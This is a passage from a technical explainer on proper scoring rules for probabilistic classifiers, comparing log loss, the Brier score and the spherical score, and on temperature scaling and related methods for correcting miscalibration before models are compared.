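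The first part is the expected score of the honest forecast. The second is the excess, which corresponds to the KL divergence for log loss. It is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. For the spherical score, the excess is ‖q‖(1 − cos θ), where ‖q‖ is the length of q and θ is the angle between p and q.

The earlier example had true probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), an overconfident forecast of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and a uniform forecast. The two forecasts' excess losses are as follows.

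| | Log loss | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident forecast | 0.171 | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| Uniform forecast | 0.297 | 0.207 | 0.157 |
| Overconfident as a share of uniform | 57% | 31% | 13% |

The scores have different units, so only the last row is comparable across columns. The overconfident forecast does better than the uniform one under all three scores. Under log loss, the penalty for this much overconfidence is more than half the penalty for the uniform forecast, but under the spherical score it is only about an eighth.

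### Rare classes, overconfidence and very bad forecasts

When the forecast is close to the truth, a short calculation shows where log loss and the Brier score part ways. Write $p_k = q_k + d_k$, where the errors $d_k$ add up to zero. Since $\ln(1 + x) \approx x - x^2/2$ for small x,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\sum_k q_k \ln\left(1 + \frac{d_k}{q_k}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(p_k - q_k)^2}{q_k}$$

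The excess Brier score is the same sum of squares without the factor of one half or the division by $q_k$. Because of that division, an error of a given size adds more log loss on a rare class than on a common one.

Suppose the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) and a model gives class 1 half a percentage point too much. If it takes that half point from class 2, the excess is 0.00005 under both scores. If it takes it from class 3, whose probability it thereby halves, the excess Brier score is still 0.00005 but the excess log loss is 0.00196, about 39 times as much. (The approximation gives only 0.00128 here, because the error is no longer small compared with the class's probability.)

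The scores also differ in how they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. For two-class forecasts that overstate and understate the larger probability by the same amount, Machete proved that log loss ranks the less confident forecast first, the spherical score ranks the more confident one first, and the Brier score ties them. For example, if the true probability is 0.8, a report of 0.9 has an excess log loss of 0.044, while a report of 0.7 has 0.026, about the same as a report of 0.88. The Brier excess is 0.02 for both 0.9 and 0.7, and the spherical excess is 0.0074 for 0.9 and 0.0105 for 0.7.

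The scores differ most on very bad forecasts. If a model gives the true class a probability of 0.001 and a single wrong class the rest, the Brier score is 1.996. Lowering the true class's probability to 0.000001 raises the Brier score only to 2.000, but doubles the log loss from 6.9 to 13.8.

This can change which model scores better, as models A and B from the five-case example show. A gave the true class 0.99 when it was right and 0.001 when it was wrong, and B gave 0.8 and 0.15. Suppose both put all the leftover probability on one wrong class. With one error in five cases, B has the lower log loss, as before, and also the lower Brier score, 0.353 against 0.399. With one error in ten, B still has the lower log loss, 0.391 against 0.700, but A has the lower Brier score, 0.200 against 0.217. The two scores rank these models differently when the error rate is between about 4% and 13%.

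### Locality

Log loss is local, meaning that it does not depend on how a forecast divides the leftover probability among the wrong classes. With three or more classes, it is the only strictly proper score with this property, apart from changes of scale and added constants. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966) while looking for ways to score students who answer test questions with probabilities.

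The proof is short. Suppose the loss is some differentiable function f of the true class's probability, so the expected loss is $\sum_k q_k f(p_k)$. If the score is strictly proper, this sum reaches its minimum at p = q. Moving a tiny amount of probability from class j to class i at that point can't change the sum to first order, which requires

$$q_i f'(q_i) = q_j f'(q_j)$$

A third class can take the remaining probability, so the product $t f'(t)$ must be the same at any two positive values of t that add up to less than 1. If two values add up to 1 or more, each can be compared with a third value small enough that its sum with either is less than 1, so the product equals some constant −a for every t between 0 and 1. Integrating $f'(t) = -a/t$ gives $f(t) = -a \ln t + b$, which is log loss multiplied by a, plus a constant b. McCutcheon (2022), in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, showed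 that the result holds even without assuming that f is differentiable.

The third class is essential because with only two classes, the other probability is always $1 - p_y$, so the Brier score, like log loss, depends only on $p_y$ and equals $2(1 - p_y)^2$.

The Brier and spherical scores are not local, so a forecast can give the true class more probability and still score worse on them. Class 1 is the true class in this table.

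| Forecast | Log loss | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.52, 0.48, 0) | 0.654 | 0.461 | 0.265 |
| (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.693 | 0.375 | 0.184 |
| (0.45, 0.55, 0) | 0.799 | 0.605 | 0.367 |
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.079 | 0.653 | 0.411 |

The first forecast has a better log loss than the second, but its Brier and spherical scores are worse because it puts all its remaining probability on class 2.

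Whether locality is desirable depends on the use. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, points out that students would think it unfair to score lower than someone who gave the right answer a lower probability. For continuous quantities, Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have instead wanted scores that give credit for probability placed near the value that occurred.

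### When the wrong top class scores better

The last two rows of the table also look odd because the forecast with the wrong top class, (0.45, 0.55, 0), scores better on all three rules than the one with the right top class, (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström, 2024) treats this as a defect and calls a score "superior" if every forecast with the right top class beats every forecast with the wrong one.

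Their remedy is to add a penalty whenever the top class is wrong. The penalty equals the worst score a forecast with the right top class can get. This is the score of a uniform forecast, which is ln K for log loss and (K − 1)/K for the Brier score. With three classes, the penalised log loss of (0.45, 0.55, 0) is 0.799 + 1.099 = 1.897, so (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) now scores better.

The penalised scores remain strictly proper if a fixed rule chooses one top class when several tie. The penalty is a multiple of the error rate, which is proper, so adding it to a strictly proper score leaves the true probabilities as the only best report. Ahmadian (2026) gives this argument in *Minimal Superior Penalties* as a correction to the original proof, and shows that it needs the tie-breaking rule.

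The code released with the 2024 paper instead treats a forecast as correct if the true class is among those tied for the highest probability. A uniform forecast is therefore never penalised. If the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), forecasting them exactly gives an expected penalised log loss of 1.030 + 0.5 × 1.099 = 1.579, while the uniform forecast gives 1.099. With 13 classes and the penalised Brier score, Ahmadian found that the uniform forecast scored better than the true probabilities for 2,999 of 3,000 randomly drawn true distributions. Trained networks almost never produce exact ties, but ties can occur at the start of training or in low-precision arithmetic.

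The original penalties are also larger than necessary. Ahmadian shows that any penalty above ln(K/2) is enough for log loss, and any penalty above (K − 1)/K − 1/2 is enough for the Brier score. With three classes, the Brier penalty only needs to exceed 0.167, a quarter of the original 0.667.

There is less evidence that the penalties help in practice. In the 2024 experiments, on nine sets of sensor and location data, models chosen using penalised scores had higher F1, a measure of classification quality that ignores confidence. In the 2026 study, average F1 rose with the penalty on ten-class problems, but the rise was not distinguishable from noise, and there was no rise on a problem with 47 classes.

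Averaged over a validation set, the penalised log loss is the log loss plus ln K times the error rate. With ten classes, one percentage point of accuracy then counts as much as 0.023 of log loss, a weight set by the number of classes rather than by what users need. Reporting log loss and accuracy separately gives the same information and lets readers choose their own weights. It is also doubtful that the forecast (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) should win, since it is nearly uniform and happens to favour the correct class by one percentage point.

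### Likelihood, codes and bets

If the cases are independent, the probability that a model gave to the whole set of labels, called its likelihood, is $e^{-NL}$, where $N$ is the number of cases and $L$ is the log loss. Bayesian statisticians compare models by the ratio of their likelihoods, and Bickel notes that the logarithmic rule is the only scoring rule consistent with weighting experts by this ratio. On 1,000 cases, a log loss lower by 0.01 corresponds to a ratio of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. That ratio is much less decisive than it sounds, because using it to compare the models assumes that one of them is exactly right. It also doesn't give the odds that the same model will have the lower log loss on new data.

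Log loss also measures how many bits are needed to send the true classes to a receiver who has the inputs and the model. An efficient code uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a class to which the model assigns probability $p$, so the log loss in bits is the average message length per label, and a model with a lower log loss compresses the labels further.

Log loss has a similar interpretation in terms of betting. Suppose a bettor divides all their money among the classes in proportion to a model's probabilities, and a winning bet pays K times the stake. Each case then multiplies their money by $K p_y$, so they lose everything if the model gives the true class a probability of zero. The logarithm of their money grows by an average of ln K minus the log loss per case. Over the five cases, betting with model B would multiply their money by 14.9, while betting with model A would leave them with 23%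 of it.

Merkle and Steyvers, discussed below, report that the economist Reinhard Selten considered this last property a defect. A single wrong forecast of 0 or 1 makes a forecaster's average log loss infinite, however good the other forecasts are. That penalty is reasonable if one such error could ruin the user. It might ruin a gambler or an insurer, but mislabeling one picture would not ruin a photo library.

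### Neutrality

Selten preferred the Brier score. Bickel describes Selten's neutrality condition, which requires the expected loss from reporting p when q is true to equal the expected loss from reporting q when p is true. Selten proved that only the quadratic rule, which is the Brier score up to scale and sign, satisfies it. The condition is appealing because, when two forecasters disagree and one is right, the other's expected loss is the same whichever of them is right.

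Excess log loss is the KL divergence, which can change greatly when the true and reported distributions are swapped. Reporting (0.99, 0.01) for a fair coin gives an excess log loss of 1.614, while reporting (0.5, 0.5) for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time gives 0.637. The excess Brier score is 0.480 in both cases.

Neutrality is less attractive when overconfidence and excessive caution have different consequences. Someone who hears 99% may skip a precaution that they would have taken at 50%, and log loss accounts for this by penalizing overconfidence more heavily. So the neutrality argument favors the Brier score only when overconfidence is no worse than excessive caution.

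Bickel reports that Friedman wanted forecasts closer to the truth, by some standard measure of distance, to get better expected scores. Friedman proved that the Brier and spherical scores meet this requirement, and conjectured that log loss does not meet it for any such measure. Nau replied that the requirement adds little beyond a consistency condition that is itself hard to justify. Among philosophers who study the accuracy of beliefs, the Brier score is more popular, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two further sets of conditions that single it out.

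### Ruling out a wrong class

Lewis and Fallis argue in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* that the Brier score gives the wrong answer in a simple case. A detective assigns probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 to three suspects, Tom, Dick and Harry. Tom did it. New evidence then clears Harry and has no bearing on the other two, so the probabilities become 1/4, 3/4 and 0. Lewis and Fallis hold that the detective is now closer to the truth, but the Brier score rates the new probabilities as less accurate.

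| | Before: (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) | After: (1/4, 3/4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, from the true class | 0.735 | 0.5625 |
| Brier, from the wrong classes | 0.367 | 0.5625 |
| Brier score | 1.102 | 1.125 |
| Spherical score | 0.771 | 0.684 |
| Log loss | 1.946 | 1.386 |

The Brier score gets worse because the evidence concentrates the probability of a wrong answer on Dick, and this outweighs the gain on Tom. Log loss always improves when a forecaster rules out a wrong class and rescales the rest, because the true class's probability must go up.

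The problem can persist through a long investigation. Suppose there are ten wrong hypotheses, each three times as probable as the true one, and evidence eliminates them one at a time. The Brier score rises with each elimination, from 1.030 with ten left to 1.125 with one left, and drops to zero only when the last one is eliminated. Log loss falls at every step, from 3.434 to 1.386 and then to zero. Lewis and Fallis conclude that a measure that behaves as the Brier score does here can't be right for science, where much of the work is eliminating false hypotheses.

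Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, replies that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. In his example, three statements A, B and C are all true, and the hypotheses are the eight possible combinations of true and false. An agent gives 0.8 to the combination in which only A is false, and most of the rest to the one in which only A is true. Learning that A is true rules out the first combination and moves almost all the probability to the second. The agent's belief in A rises from 0.2 to 1, but its belief in B and in C falls from about 0.81 to 0.03. Dunn thinks the loss of accuracy about B and C outweighs the gain about A, even though the agent has correctly ruled out a false hypothesis. The example also counts against log loss, which improves because the probability of the fully correct combination goes up.

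This reply weakens the elimination argument but gives little support to the Brier score. The Brier score depends on how concentrated the probability on wrong answers is, not on whether those answers are nearly right. If a photograph shows one breed of terrier, all three scores give the same penalty for assigning 0.4 to another breed as for assigning 0.4 to "aeroplane". Dunn therefore criticizes the ordinary Brier score too, and recommends weighted scores. Park's *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, another reply to Fallis and Lewis, also calls their conclusions hasty.

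The elimination argument concerns the score of a single case, so it matters less for validation sets, where scores are averaged. If the detective's probabilities are calibrated, then over many cases where Harry is innocent, Tom is guilty in a quarter and Dick in the rest. Clearing Harry raises the Brier score from 1.102 to 1.125 in Tom's cases but lowers it from 0.531 to 0.125 in Dick's, so the average falls from 0.673 to 0.375.

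### How often the choice changes a ranking

Bickel simulated groups of forecasters and compared their rankings on a single question under the three scores. The table shows his average rank correlations for groups of 200, where 1 means identical rankings. The last column shows the minimum drop in rank, as a share of the group, among the tenth of forecasters who would lose the most places if the Brier score replaced log loss.

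| Classes | Brier and log loss | Spherical and log loss | Spherical and Brier | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.997 | 6.9% |
| 6 | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 9.4% |
| 8 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.984 | 11.1% |

The correlations are high, but they come from simulations in which every forecaster gave the true class at least as much probability as a uniform guess would. This excludes confident mistakes, on which the scores differ most.

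He also analyzed real data from five years of a Stanford exam on decision analysis. The 1,030 students assigned probabilities to the four possible answers to each of 15 questions, knowing that the logarithmic rule would determine their marks. When he ranked the students by their total Brier score instead, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.991. For single questions, the correlation ranged from 0.906 to 0.999, and on one question a tenth of the students would have dropped by at least 21% of the places in the ranking. These students had good reason to avoid extreme probabilities on answers they weren't sure of.

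Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, found much less agreement when they compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 two-outcome world events. The rank correlation between the Brier score and log loss was only 0.15. One person came third on the Brier score and last on log loss, after making extreme forecasts, some of which were wrong. With ten people the correlation is very imprecise (a rough 95% interval is −0.5 to 0.7), but the two scores did rank these ten differently.

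With two outcomes, the scores can disagree when averaged over events, because a confident mistake makes up a much larger share of the average log loss than of the average Brier score. Locality can't explain this disagreement, since all three scores rank the forecasts for any single two-outcome event identically.

In the same project, Merkle and Steyvers asked more broadly how many of 624 forecasters did worse than the crowd's average forecast. By the Brier score, 519 (83%) did, and the share was similar under log loss. The number fell to 333 (53%) under another strictly proper score, which puts most of its weight on low forecasts for events that then happen.

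The choice between log loss and the Brier score matters little when forecasters are cautious and a lot when a few are confidently wrong. It therefore matters for an overconfident neural network, which is more like the person who fell from third place to last than like the Stanford students.

### Which score to use

A useful way to choose is to ask what decisions the probabilities will inform. Take a two-class problem in which a doctor orders a test if the predicted risk exceeds some threshold t. Let a needless test cost t and a missed case cost 1 − t, which makes t the right threshold for that doctor. Gneiting and Raftery, building on work by Schervish, explain that a proper score adds up these costs over all thresholds, with weights that depend on the score. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss weights them by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and 101 at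 a threshold of 1%. For a case that turns out positive, the total cost is

$$\int_p^1 (1 - t)\,\frac{1}{t(1 - t)}\,dt = -\ln p$$

which is the log loss.

Log loss is therefore the better choice when rare classes matter or when people will act on small probabilities, as in screening for a serious disease. It is also better when a later step will multiply the probabilities or combine them with other evidence, because an output of 0.000001 instead of 0.001 then makes a thousandfold difference.

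The Brier score is safer when some labels are wrong. If 1% of the validation labels are wrong and the network gives each wrong label a probability of 0.000001, those cases add 0.138 to the log loss but at most 0.02 to the Brier score. The Brier score also stays finite when rounding has turned a saved probability into zero. It is a reasonable main score when the relevant thresholds lie in the middle of the probability range and no single error is catastrophic.

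The case for the spherical score is weak. It penalizes overconfidence the least of the three. Like the Brier score, it depends on how probability is spread across the wrong classes, and it lacks log loss's connection to likelihoods and bets.

If the relative costs of the two kinds of error in a two-class problem are known, Merkle and Steyvers suggest choosing a proper score to match them. They also warn that propriety constrains the forecaster much more than the person who picks the score. Developers should choose the main score before they see the results and report the other beside it. When log loss and the Brier score disagree about two models, it helps to check first the few cases with the largest log losses, which may be mislabelled. If the labels are correct, recalibrating both models and scoring them again will show whether misplaced confidence caused the disagreement.

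## Correcting miscalibration before comparing models

Model 1 in the earlier example was more accurate than Model 2 but had a higher log loss until recalibration. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, often removes most of this kind of miscalibration in a fraction of a second. Anyone who compares networks by log loss therefore has to decide whether to apply it first.

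### How overconfidence raises log loss

Overconfidence lowers log loss on training data, but not on held-out data. Suppose a three-class network always gives its top class the same probability and splits the rest evenly between the other two. It classifies every training example correctly, but only 80% of held-out examples. Raising the top-class probability always lowers the training log loss, but above 0.8 it raises the held-out log loss.

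| Probability of the top class | Training log loss | Held-out log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.639 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.779 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.068 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.521 |

Because the network makes no mistakes on the training data, more confidence always lowers its training loss. Held-out accuracy is 80% in every row, and the held-out loss is lowest when confidence matches that accuracy. In the last row, the held-out loss is higher than the 1.099 of a uniform guess.

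In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explain that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. A larger network has more capacity to do this. In their experiments, calibration got worse as networks became deeper and wider, and when training used less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim to have shown that these changes caused the miscalibration.

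### A ranking that changed after correction

The same paper has the best-known example of a model ranking that depends on whether the correction is applied. Guo and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. They fitted a temperature for each network on 5,000 validation images and measured log loss on 10,000 test images.

| Network | Test error | Log loss before | Log loss after |
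|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 with stochastic depth | 24.9% | 1.116 | 0.861 |
| DenseNet-40 | 26.5% | 1.013 | 0.903 |
| ResNet-110 | 27.8% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| Wide ResNet-32 | 28.0% | 1.343 | 1.057 |
| LeNet-5 | 44.9% | 1.664 | 1.656 |

Before the correction, DenseNet-40 had the lowest log loss, although the ResNet with stochastic depth (a training method that skips layers at random) made fewer errors. After the correction, that ResNet had the lowest log loss, the other two ResNets had swapped places, and the ranking by log loss matched the ranking by test error.

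The correction made almost no difference to LeNet-5, a much older and smaller design whose confidence was already about right. Before the correction, ResNet-110's log loss was only 10% lower than LeNet-5's, even though LeNet-5's error rate was 17 percentage points higher. After the correction, ResNet-110's log loss was 37% lower.

On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, DenseNet-40 again had a lower log loss than the ResNet with stochastic depth before correction (0.223 against 0.296) and a higher one afterwards (0.175 against 0.172), though the second gap is too small to be strong evidence. Many current networks are underconfident, unlike these older ones, but miscalibration in either direction causes the same ranking problem.

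### Temperature scaling, step by step

The method leaves the network's weights alone. Developers run the trained network on labelled examples that it did not train on, save the logits, and choose one positive number T, the temperature. The new probabilities are

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures bring them closer to uniform, and lower ones move probability towards the top class. Accuracy stays the same because dividing every logit by the same positive temperature keeps the logits in the same order.

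Model 1, for example, forecasts (0.95, 0.025, 0.025) when it should forecast (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Its top logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.95/0.025) = 3.638, but the correct forecast needs a difference of ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.079. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 3.638/2.079, or about 1.75, therefore gives the correct forecast.

In practice a network's forecasts vary from case to case, and developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the fitting examples. The search is easier with β = 1/T, because the loss is then

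$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta z_{i y_i}\right]$$

where $z_{ik}$ is the logit of class k in case i and $y_i$ is the true class. Its slope is

$$L'(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik} z_{ik} - z_{i y_i}\right]$$

which is the average difference between the logit that the model's own probabilities predict and the logit of the true class. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the second derivative is the average variance of the logits under those probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the curve is convex and a search can't get stuck in a false minimum.

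The loss is not convex in T, the variable most software has searched over. In their work on early stopping, Berta and colleagues recommend searching over β by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval and keeps the half where the slope changes sign.

The choice of software can affect log loss more than one would expect for a one-parameter fit. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) compared three implementations on the same 1,365 tabular-data experiments. Log loss fell by an average of 0.0148 with the paper's own code and 0.0116 with another package, but rose by 0.0278 with the original code of Guo and colleagues. That code had a convergence bug, which its developers have since fixed. A simple safeguard is to check that the fitted temperature gives a lower loss on the fitting data than T = 1 does.

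If the logits are not available, temperature scaling works just as well on the logarithms of the probabilities. For each example, these differ from the logits only by a constant shared across classes, which does not change the softmax output. But if rounding has turned a probability into zero, it stays zero at any temperature.

The temperature fit fails if the model classifies every fitting example correctly, because the loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, just as training loss keeps falling as a model grows more confident. Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies, forbidding temperatures below 1 or regularising the fit slightly. The second is usually preferable because the first also prevents correcting a model that is underconfident.

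### A quick check for overconfidence

The slope formula leads to a test that needs no fitting at all. The entropy of a forecast is the expected log loss if that forecast were true. For case i at inverse temperature β, the actual loss and the entropy are

$$\text{loss}_i = \ln \sum_k e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta z_{i y_i}, \qquad H_i = \ln \sum_k e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta \sum_k p_{ik} z_{ik}$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the log-sum-exp, and averaging over the cases gives

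$$L(\beta) - \bar{H}(\beta) = \beta\, L'(\beta)$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the forecasts. At the best temperature the slope is zero, so **the average log loss equals the average predicted entropy**. Guo and colleagues had already noted in a figure caption that the two coincide after fitting. Mattei and Loureiro give the full derivation and interpret it as matching the loss the model predicts to the loss it gets.

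The check compares the average log loss with the average entropy, both computed on held-out data from the uncorrected probabilities (β = 1). If the log loss is higher, its slope with respect to β is positive, so a smaller β (a higher temperature) would lower the loss, and the model is overconfident on average. If the log loss is lower, the model is underconfident.

Model 1 has an average entropy of 0.233 and a log loss of 0.779, so it is overconfident. Temperature scaling brings both to 0.639, which lowers the log loss by 0.140. This reduction is much smaller than the original gap of 0.546 between log loss and entropy. The gap measures how steep the loss curve is at T = 1, and a curve that is steep there can still reach its minimum after a small change in T.

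Passing the check doesn't prove that a model is calibrated, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a two-class model always gives its top class a probability of 0.9. It predicts each class half the time. Its class 1 predictions are right 82% of the time, and its class 2 predictions are right 98% of the time. Its log loss and average entropy are both 0.325, so changing the temperature can't reduce the loss. Replacing each of its two forecasts with the observed frequencies would cut the log loss to 0.285. Correcting this kind of error requires a method that can adjust the classes separately.

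### The calibrated log-likelihood

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only at each model's best temperature. They call the log-likelihood at that temperature the calibrated log-likelihood. It is the negative of the log loss after temperature scaling, so higher is better.

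The practical problem is where to find data for the fit. Datasets such as CIFAR-100 come with a public training set and a public test set but no validation set. Holding back some of the training set gives a network that has learned from fewer examples, which makes it hard to compare with published networks that used them all. Ashukha and colleagues instead divide the test set:

1. Split the test set at random into two equal halves.
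2. Fit the temperature on the first half, and compute the score on the second half at that temperature.
3. Swap the halves, repeat step 2, and average the two scores.
4. Do all of this for five random splits and average the results.

Each case is scored at a temperature fitted without it, so the fit can't make the model look better than it is by adapting to the labels used for scoring. Repeating the splits reduces the noise from any one division of the data. But the procedure fits ten temperatures and reports an average result over all of them, so developers who want to release a corrected model still have to fit one final temperature, on data that they don't use for the final score.

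The correction reversed a comparison on ImageNet. Ashukha and colleagues tested ensembles of ResNet-50 networks with and without test-time augmentation, which averages the predictions for several randomly altered copies of each image. Augmentation made the ensembles' log-likelihood worse at the default temperature but better at the best temperature. This is probably because averaging over altered copies spreads out the probabilities, which then have to be sharpened before the log-likelihood reflects the better predictions.

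Several Bayesian methods looked better than ordinary networks before temperature scaling, but in most cases the ordinary networks matched them afterward. The Bayesian methods' advantage had come largely from a better temperature, which an ordinary network can get by fitting one parameter.

Across the methods in the study, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86 before correction and above 0.95 after it. This is consistent with the CIFAR-100 table, where correction made the two rankings agree. The corrected score therefore provides less information beyond accuracy than the raw score appears to, at least for image classifiers like these. It can still distinguish models of equal accuracy, such as Models 2 and 3 in the earlier example.

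### Score the system that will be used

Comparing models by their corrected log loss hides miscalibration that will affect users if the developers release the network without the correction. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet with stochastic depth had the best corrected log loss, 0.861. But its uncorrected log loss was 1.116, compared with 1.013 for DenseNet-40, so DenseNet-40 would be better for an application that used the raw probabilities.

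Ashukha and colleagues answer that the calibrated log-likelihood treats the network and its correction as a single system. This is a good answer when someone will apply the correction. It is also reasonable for research on architectures or training methods, where a badly set temperature is easy to fix and would only obscure the comparison. But it is a poor answer for a released product whose users will see uncorrected probabilities.

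Developers should therefore score the system that people will use, as in the example of the hospital choosing between Models 1 and 2. If that system includes a temperature, they should fit it on data outside the test set. Reporting both the raw and the corrected log loss takes little extra work. Every model in the comparison should get the same treatment, since correcting a new method but not its baselines would favour the new method.

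The rule also applies to the data used to fit the correction. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that a correction fitted on validation data carried over to test data from the same source and made confidence comparable across models. The result can differ when the test data are harder.

*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) tested networks that sorted brain scans into three tumour types and a no-tumour class. The networks were 98–99% accurate on the validation data but underconfident, so the fitted temperatures, between 0.58 and 0.68, sharpened their forecasts. The sharpened forecasts were overconfident on the harder test set, where log loss stayed the same or rose slightly. Expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) still fell in eight of nine runs, so a team that looked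 only at ECE would have concluded that the correction worked.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) fitted a temperature on clean images for EVA, a recent vision network, and tested it on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs. The temperature raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 1.8 percentage points at the second-highest level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the highest. Developers who expect their inputs to change should therefore check the corrected model on changed inputs before relying on it.

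### How well calibrated current networks are

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that some of the newest and most accurate, including Vision Transformers, were also among the best calibrated. Many people still assume that neural networks in general are overconfident, as most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were. Several of the 16 families overlapped in a plot of raw calibration error against accuracy, but separated clearly after temperature scaling corrected the simple over- or underconfidence that had hidden their differences.

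More recent image networks are often underconfident. Hekler and colleagues found this in all three that they tested on ImageNet (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 3.8%. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, at 1.6% compared with 2.1% for the Vision Transformer. The study did not establish whether architecture, pretraining or regularisation caused the underconfidence.

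Medical image classifiers can be underconfident too. The brain-scan networks with temperatures of 0.58 to 0.68 were trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction for Architecture-Agnostic Brain Tumor* (2026) reports an average temperature of 0.62 for two other brain-scan networks. The correction worked well for those two, cutting ECE from about 7% to about 2%.

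Fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model to a narrower task, often makes calibration worse. In their early-stopping paper, Berta and colleagues suggest that this is because large-scale pretraining often passes over the data only once, which leaves little opportunity to overfit, while fine-tuning usually passes over a smaller dataset several times. The model can then lower its training loss by becoming more confident on examples it has already learned.

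How much fine-tuning worsens calibration varies a lot with the model and the method. *M-PFT* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on classes absent from the fine-tuning data. CLIP's average ECE was 4.4% without tuning. After text-prompt tuning, it was 12.6% with the CoOp method and 3.7% with MMRL. *TabTune* (2025) compared pretrained models for tabular data. Full fine-tuning raised TabICL's ECE from 2–4% to 8–15%, while TabPFN's stayed between about 3% and 5%.

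Language models follow a similar pattern. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turn base models into assistants, worsen calibration even when they improve accuracy.

Miscalibration can be large. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) needed a temperature of 3.3 to correct Google's Gemma 3 12B on questions with two possible answers. At that temperature, a stated probability of 99% becomes about 80%. The researchers chose the temperature that minimised ECE, so the one that minimises log loss may be somewhat different.

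*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated on shifted data than classifiers trained from scratch, even those with a strong calibration correction. Fine-tuning can make a pretrained model less well calibrated and still leave it better calibrated than a network trained from scratch.

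A network's age or type is not a reliable guide to whether it is overconfident or underconfident. Comparing its log loss with its predicted entropy shows which, and takes one line of code. The check is worth repeating after every round of fine-tuning, because a temperature that suited the pretrained model may be wrong for the fine-tuned one.

### More flexible corrections

A single temperature can't help the two-class model above that was overconfident about one class and underconfident about the other. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which replaces the logits z with Wz + b before softmax. W is a K × K matrix and b adds a constant to each class's logit. Vector scaling is a simpler version that gives each class only its own multiplier and constant.

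Matrix scaling has K(K + 1) parameters, or 10,100 for 100 classes. Fitted on only 5,000 images, it overfitted badly. On CIFAR-100 it raised the log loss of the ResNet with stochastic depth from 1.116 to 1.818 and its test error from 24.9% to 35.1%. For years this was a good reason to use nothing more complex than temperature scaling.

Structured matrix scaling, which Berta and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper of that name, uses penalties to control the overfitting. It applies temperature scaling first, then fits a matrix with a penalty on each further change to the logits. The penalties grow with the number of classes and shrink with the number of fitting examples. With little data the method stays close to temperature scaling, and with more data it can correct individual classes and pairs of classes.

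The table gives the change in test log loss for several methods. The first column of results shows averages over the 1,365 tabular experiments. The second is for a ResNet-110 with stochastic depth on CIFAR-100, from a different training run than the one in Guo and colleagues' table.

| Method | Tabular average | ResNet on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0148 | −0.410 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | −0.0053 | −0.421 |
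| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.0642 | +37.586 |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.0210 | −0.437 |

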